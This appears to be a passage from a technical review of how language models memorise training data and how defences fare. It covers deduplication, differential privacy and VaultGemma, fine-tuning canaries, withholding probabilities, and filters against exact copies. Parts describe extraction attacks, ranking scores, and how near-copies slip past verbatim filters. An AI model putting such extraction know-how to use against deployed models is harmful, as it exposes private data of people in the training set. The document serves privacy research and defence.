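If repetition drives memorisation, removing repeated text should reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data of several models and how often it appeared in a large amount of text generated by each model. A sequence with ten copies in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, whereas a model that reproduced text in proportion to its frequency would have generated it ten times as often. If the relation follows a power law, the output rate grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies, so halving the copies cuts the rate to an eighth. Training for twice as many passes roughly tripled the number of training sequences generated, regardless of how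 many copies they had.

Duplicates also make the ranking step easier. Kandpal and colleagues took the three reference scores from the attack on GPT-2 (a smaller model, zlib and lower case) and tested them on model-generated text. All three did little better than chance at recognising training sequences that occurred once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the text not in the training data, the smaller-model score caught up to 60% of the heavily repeated sequences and 10% of those that occurred once.

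"Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models" compares two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a 750-gigabyte collection of web text, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. The smaller-model score identified the remaining copies almost as well as before, with its area under the ROC curve falling from 0.88 to 0.87, while the zlib score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and the lowercase score from 0.86 to 0.68. Removing duplicates therefore mainly reduces how much training text a model reproduces, and an attacker can often still identify the copies that remain.

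Deduplicating the training data helps protect against extraction. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that it also makes training faster, because the data sets are smaller, and that the resulting models predict text as well as before, and sometimes better.

The effect of deduplication depends on what the cleaning program treats as a duplicate. Many web collections only drop pages that are identical to another page, so a page that lists the same link 300 times stays in with all its repeats if no other page matches it. Searching for repeated sequences instead of repeated pages catches more, but with a minimum length of 50 tokens it misses phone numbers, account numbers and short codes. A lower minimum would also delete ordinary phrases. An exact search also misses near-copies that differ by a name or a date, and Kandpal and colleagues describe finding them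 as an open problem.

A developer can also search the data for secrets and delete them. Carlini and colleagues recommend this but do not rely on it, because no list of patterns covers every format and typing error. They tried to automate the search by training two models on separate parts of the data and deleting the sentences to which one model assigned a much higher likelihood than the other. The method missed some secrets, and it cannot detect a secret that occurs in both parts.

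### Ordinary regularisation

Regularisation methods keep a model from overfitting. Carlini and colleagues tested three of them on the small character-level model with a planted nine-digit number, and none stopped their search from recovering the number.

Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss. Carlini and colleagues' model did not overfit the full five megabytes of financial news, so they trained it on a twentieth of the text, which it did overfit. Weight decay then improved predictions on new text but did not change the exposure of the planted number. Dropout switches off a random share of the network at each training step. They trained ten models at each of several dropout rates from 0% to 90% and found no significant reduction in memorisation. Above 30%, dropout made the model worse at its task.

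The third method, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely. Carlini and colleagues rounded every parameter to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The loss on held-out text barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.19, and the planted number still ranked first. The quantised model was about 0.6 megabytes, while the training text was 1.7 megabytes even when compressed, so the model was too small to hold a full copy. It could still store a nine-digit number, which needs only about 30 bits.

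Regularisation methods act on the average loss, which a single memorised sentence hardly affects. The tests covered one small recurrent network, so they show that regularisation can fail to stop memorisation, but they don't rule out that it reduces memorisation in a large transformer.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy is the only method here that comes with a proof. It requires that the training procedure would produce almost the same range of models with or without any one record. For a training procedure *A*, two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

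$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

With ε = 2, adding a record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ, a tiny allowance for failure.

Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step:

1. Compute the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter change, separately for every record in the batch.
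2. Clip it: if a record's gradient is longer than a fixed threshold, shrink it to the threshold.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the threshold.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

Differentially private training clips each record's gradient to limit how far that record can move the model, then adds noise to hide its remaining influence. Large batches help because they spread the noise over more records. Clipping takes extra memory and time because it needs a separate gradient for each record, which ordinary training does not. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that private training uses much more memory and time than ordinary training. The 2019 implementation by Carlini and colleagues was 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training.

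They trained the small character-level model on the financial news with one planted number, at several strengths of protection:

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Differential privacy | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Differential privacy | 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| Differential privacy | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Differential privacy | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
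| Differential privacy | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Differential privacy | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The search recovered the number only from the model trained without differential privacy. Exposure fell to 2.8 even at an ε of a billion, which gives no meaningful guarantee because it allows one record to change the odds of an outcome by a factor of up to *e* to the power of a billion. About one canary in seven would score that high by chance in a model that had memorised nothing. The noise at that setting was negligible, so gradient clipping probably caused most of the drop. The weakest protection raised the test loss by about 8% and the strongest by 44%.

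Poorer fit to the data does not by itself explain why the protected models memorised less. An unprotected model trained with a simpler optimiser had a test loss of 1.86, worse than any model in the table, yet the number still had an exposure of 9.5. But each row describes one small model and one canary, so the test cannot show that clipping with almost no noise would protect a large model against a determined attacker.

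### A billion-parameter private model

The largest test so far is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens it had used for its Gemma 2 models, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per update.

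The memorisation test used about a million passages from the training data. The model was given 50 tokens of each, and its output was compared with the next 50. No output matched exactly or came within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had a detectable rate of memorisation on the same test. The test used only one prompt length, and a different prompt can bring out text it missed, but the formal guarantee supports the result.

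VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or people. In the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but generally can supply one that many sequences mention. They add that protecting all of a user's data as a unit would be better where developers know which data belong to whom. Data preparation also split long documents across several sequences, and sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with repeated sequences counted as separate units.

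For seven copies, the standard argument multiplies ε by seven, which raises the permitted factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that this overstates the extra memorisation that copies allow, but its exact limit also loosens with each copy. Because copies weaken the guarantee, Kandpal and colleagues recommend removing duplicates even when training with differential privacy.

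Che and colleagues also worked out how hard a secret must be to guess before differential privacy reliably prevents its extraction. Suppose an attacker may submit a list of *m* guesses, and the developer wants the chance of success to stay below τ, which can be at most one half. With δ = 0, the guarantee is enough if

$$H_\infty \;\geq\; \varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2\frac{m}{\tau}$$

*H*∞ is the secret's min-entropy, which is minus log₂ of the probability of its most likely value, given everything the attacker knew beforehand. With ε = 2, 100 guesses and a tolerated risk of 1%, the secret needs at least 16.2 bits. A random nine-digit number meets this threshold with 29.9 bits, but a random four-digit code has only 13.3. A hundred blind guesses have a 1% chance of including the four-digit code, and under the guarantee, access to the model could raise that chance to as much as 7.4%. Differential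 privacy therefore gives little protection to a secret with only a few plausible values, such as a diagnosis from a short list.

### What privacy costs in knowledge

VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. It answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, it scored 39.1%, behind Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%).

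Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often models make false statements. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title, split the text into single claims and used a program to check each claim against the Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Human judges agreed only moderately with the program on individual claims, so the percentages are rough. In a separate experiment on fine-tuned models, however, both the judges and the program found more errors after private training.

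Ramesh and colleagues also planted invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model could recall a fact that occurred once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. A model can learn common facts with a much smaller ε if its batches are large enough, as VaultGemma did. But private training treats a rare fact and a rare secret alike, so protecting the secret means losing the fact.

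Developers can limit the loss by pretraining normally and using differential privacy only when fine-tuning on private data. As Sinha and colleagues stress, the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in pretraining can still be extracted. The model may also learn little from private fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI products. The share of correct claims about those products rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but fell to 31.6% with differentially private fine-tuning at an ε of 8. Google researchers are still working on the method, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for auditing and deploying privately tuned models.

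### Fine-tuning when the answer is already in the prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on pairs of a message and the desired reply. The model reads both, but the developer computes the loss only on the reply. In October 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that memorisation of a secret in the reply depends heavily on whether the message also contains it.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify customer queries to a bank. They planted canaries, training examples with a made-up customer name and a four-digit reference code in the reply. Some customer messages also contained the code, while others had it blacked out. When the researchers tested the fine-tuned models, they always blacked out the code in the message.

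When the code was visible in the message, the median exposure stayed at chance level, below 1.2, even after 64 appearances. When the code was blacked out, it reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The pattern was the same for longer codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots. Its median exposure was 1.39 after 128 appearances with the code visible, but reached the maximum after four with the code hidden.

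The models had learned to copy the code from the message. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put in a different code, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new one every time. Copying is enough to predict the reply, so training does little to link the code to the customer. If the code is missing from the message, the model can only predict it by memorising it. *TRAP* (2026), another study of fine-tuning, also found more memorisation when the model could not derive a secret from the rest of the record.

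A developer who removes secrets from the messages but leaves them in the replies therefore creates the worst case. The obvious remedy is to remove them from both. Disguising the code gives partial protection at best. When the screenshots showed the codes in binary, exposure was between the two extremes for codes that appeared up to 16 times and close to the maximum for codes that appeared more often.

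The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also affects exposure. With a constant rate, canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.68, and those in the last fifth had 13.29. With a rate that fell towards zero, the early canaries were more exposed, with a median of 8.76 compared with 1.32 for the late ones. Following the advice to place sensitive data early may therefore increase its exposure in fine-tuning with a falling rate.

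*TRAP* lists other avoidable causes of memorisation, including high learning rates, small training sets and training beyond the point where the loss on held-out text is lowest. Stopping at that point doesn't solve the problem, since the small model trained on financial news had fully memorised its canary by then.

Every canary in the October study had the code in the reply, so the results do not cover secrets that occur only in messages. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn that the low exposure for visible codes is not a privacy guarantee, because they tested synthetic codes and a limited set of prompts.

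Later fine-tuning on other data does not reliably erase a secret. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on Enron emails and then on general instructions. After the second round, they extracted fewer email addresses with all four types of prompt, but with three of the four they extracted about as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more.

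### Withholding token probabilities

A company that offers a model as a service can return only the text and withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and Anthropic did with Claude in the 2026 comparison by Liu, Evans and Xiong. Without the probabilities, neither the tree search for a secret of known format nor the scores for ranking free text work directly.

Without access to the model's probabilities, an attacker has to estimate them by counting how often each sequence appears in samples. The planted number 281265017 had a probability of about 1 in 25,000, and the runner-up about 1 in 386,000. In 250,000 samples, the planted number would appear about ten times and the runner-up probably once or not at all, so the secret would still stand out. The tree search needed up to 100,000 queries for a well-memorised number, so withholding probabilities does not greatly increase the number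 needed. Withholding them matters far more for weakly memorised secrets. To distinguish a sequence with a probability of one in a billion from other candidates, an attacker would need billions of samples, whereas someone with the probabilities can score any given candidate with a single query.

How much an attacker loses without the target model's likelihoods also depends on the task. Ranking adds little when the attacker already has the opening of a document, as the extraction benchmark showed. Attackers who sample freely need ranking to narrow a large amount of text to a short list. They can still score the text with an open model or search the web for it, but neither method measures how likely the text was under the target model.

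Extracting a whole book does not require ranking candidates, as the near-complete extraction of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. An attacker who can recognise the text or compare it with a published copy has little need for probabilities.

### Filters that block exact copies

A filter checks the model's output against the training data before the user sees it. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes two designs, one of which generates the whole text, discards it if it matches the training data, and tries again. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter of this general kind, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code.

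The other design works during generation. Before accepting a token, the software checks whether it would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, the software sets the token's probability to zero and samples another. To make the check fast, Ippolito and colleagues stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally reports one that isn't stored. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the table took up 1.6 gigabytes if it held only runs that occurred more than once, and 40.5 gigabytes if it held them all. The filtering did not make the model worse at other tasks.

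The filter is designed to block every stored run of ten tokens, but the model is still as likely as before to follow the memorised passage. When the filter blocks one token, the model takes its next choice, perhaps an ampersand for "and" or a different punctuation mark, then continues with the original wording until the filter blocks it again. The output is a near-copy that a reader would recognise at once, even when no one tries to get round the filter. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that a filter for exact copies gives a false sense of privacy.

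To see how much memorised text an exact-match test misses even without a filter, they counted outputs whose wording closely overlapped with the true ending. In the worst case, this doubled the share of passages that counted as memorised. They caution that such a measure misses some memorised text and flags some text that isn't memorised, so a filter built on it would also block harmless text.

The filter can miss secrets shorter than the run of text it checks, such as a phone number or a door code, and shortening the run would block common phrases. The compact version of the table also leaves out text that occurs only once in the training data, where private details are most likely to be. The filter is part of the service rather than the model, so anyone who can download the weights can run the model without it.
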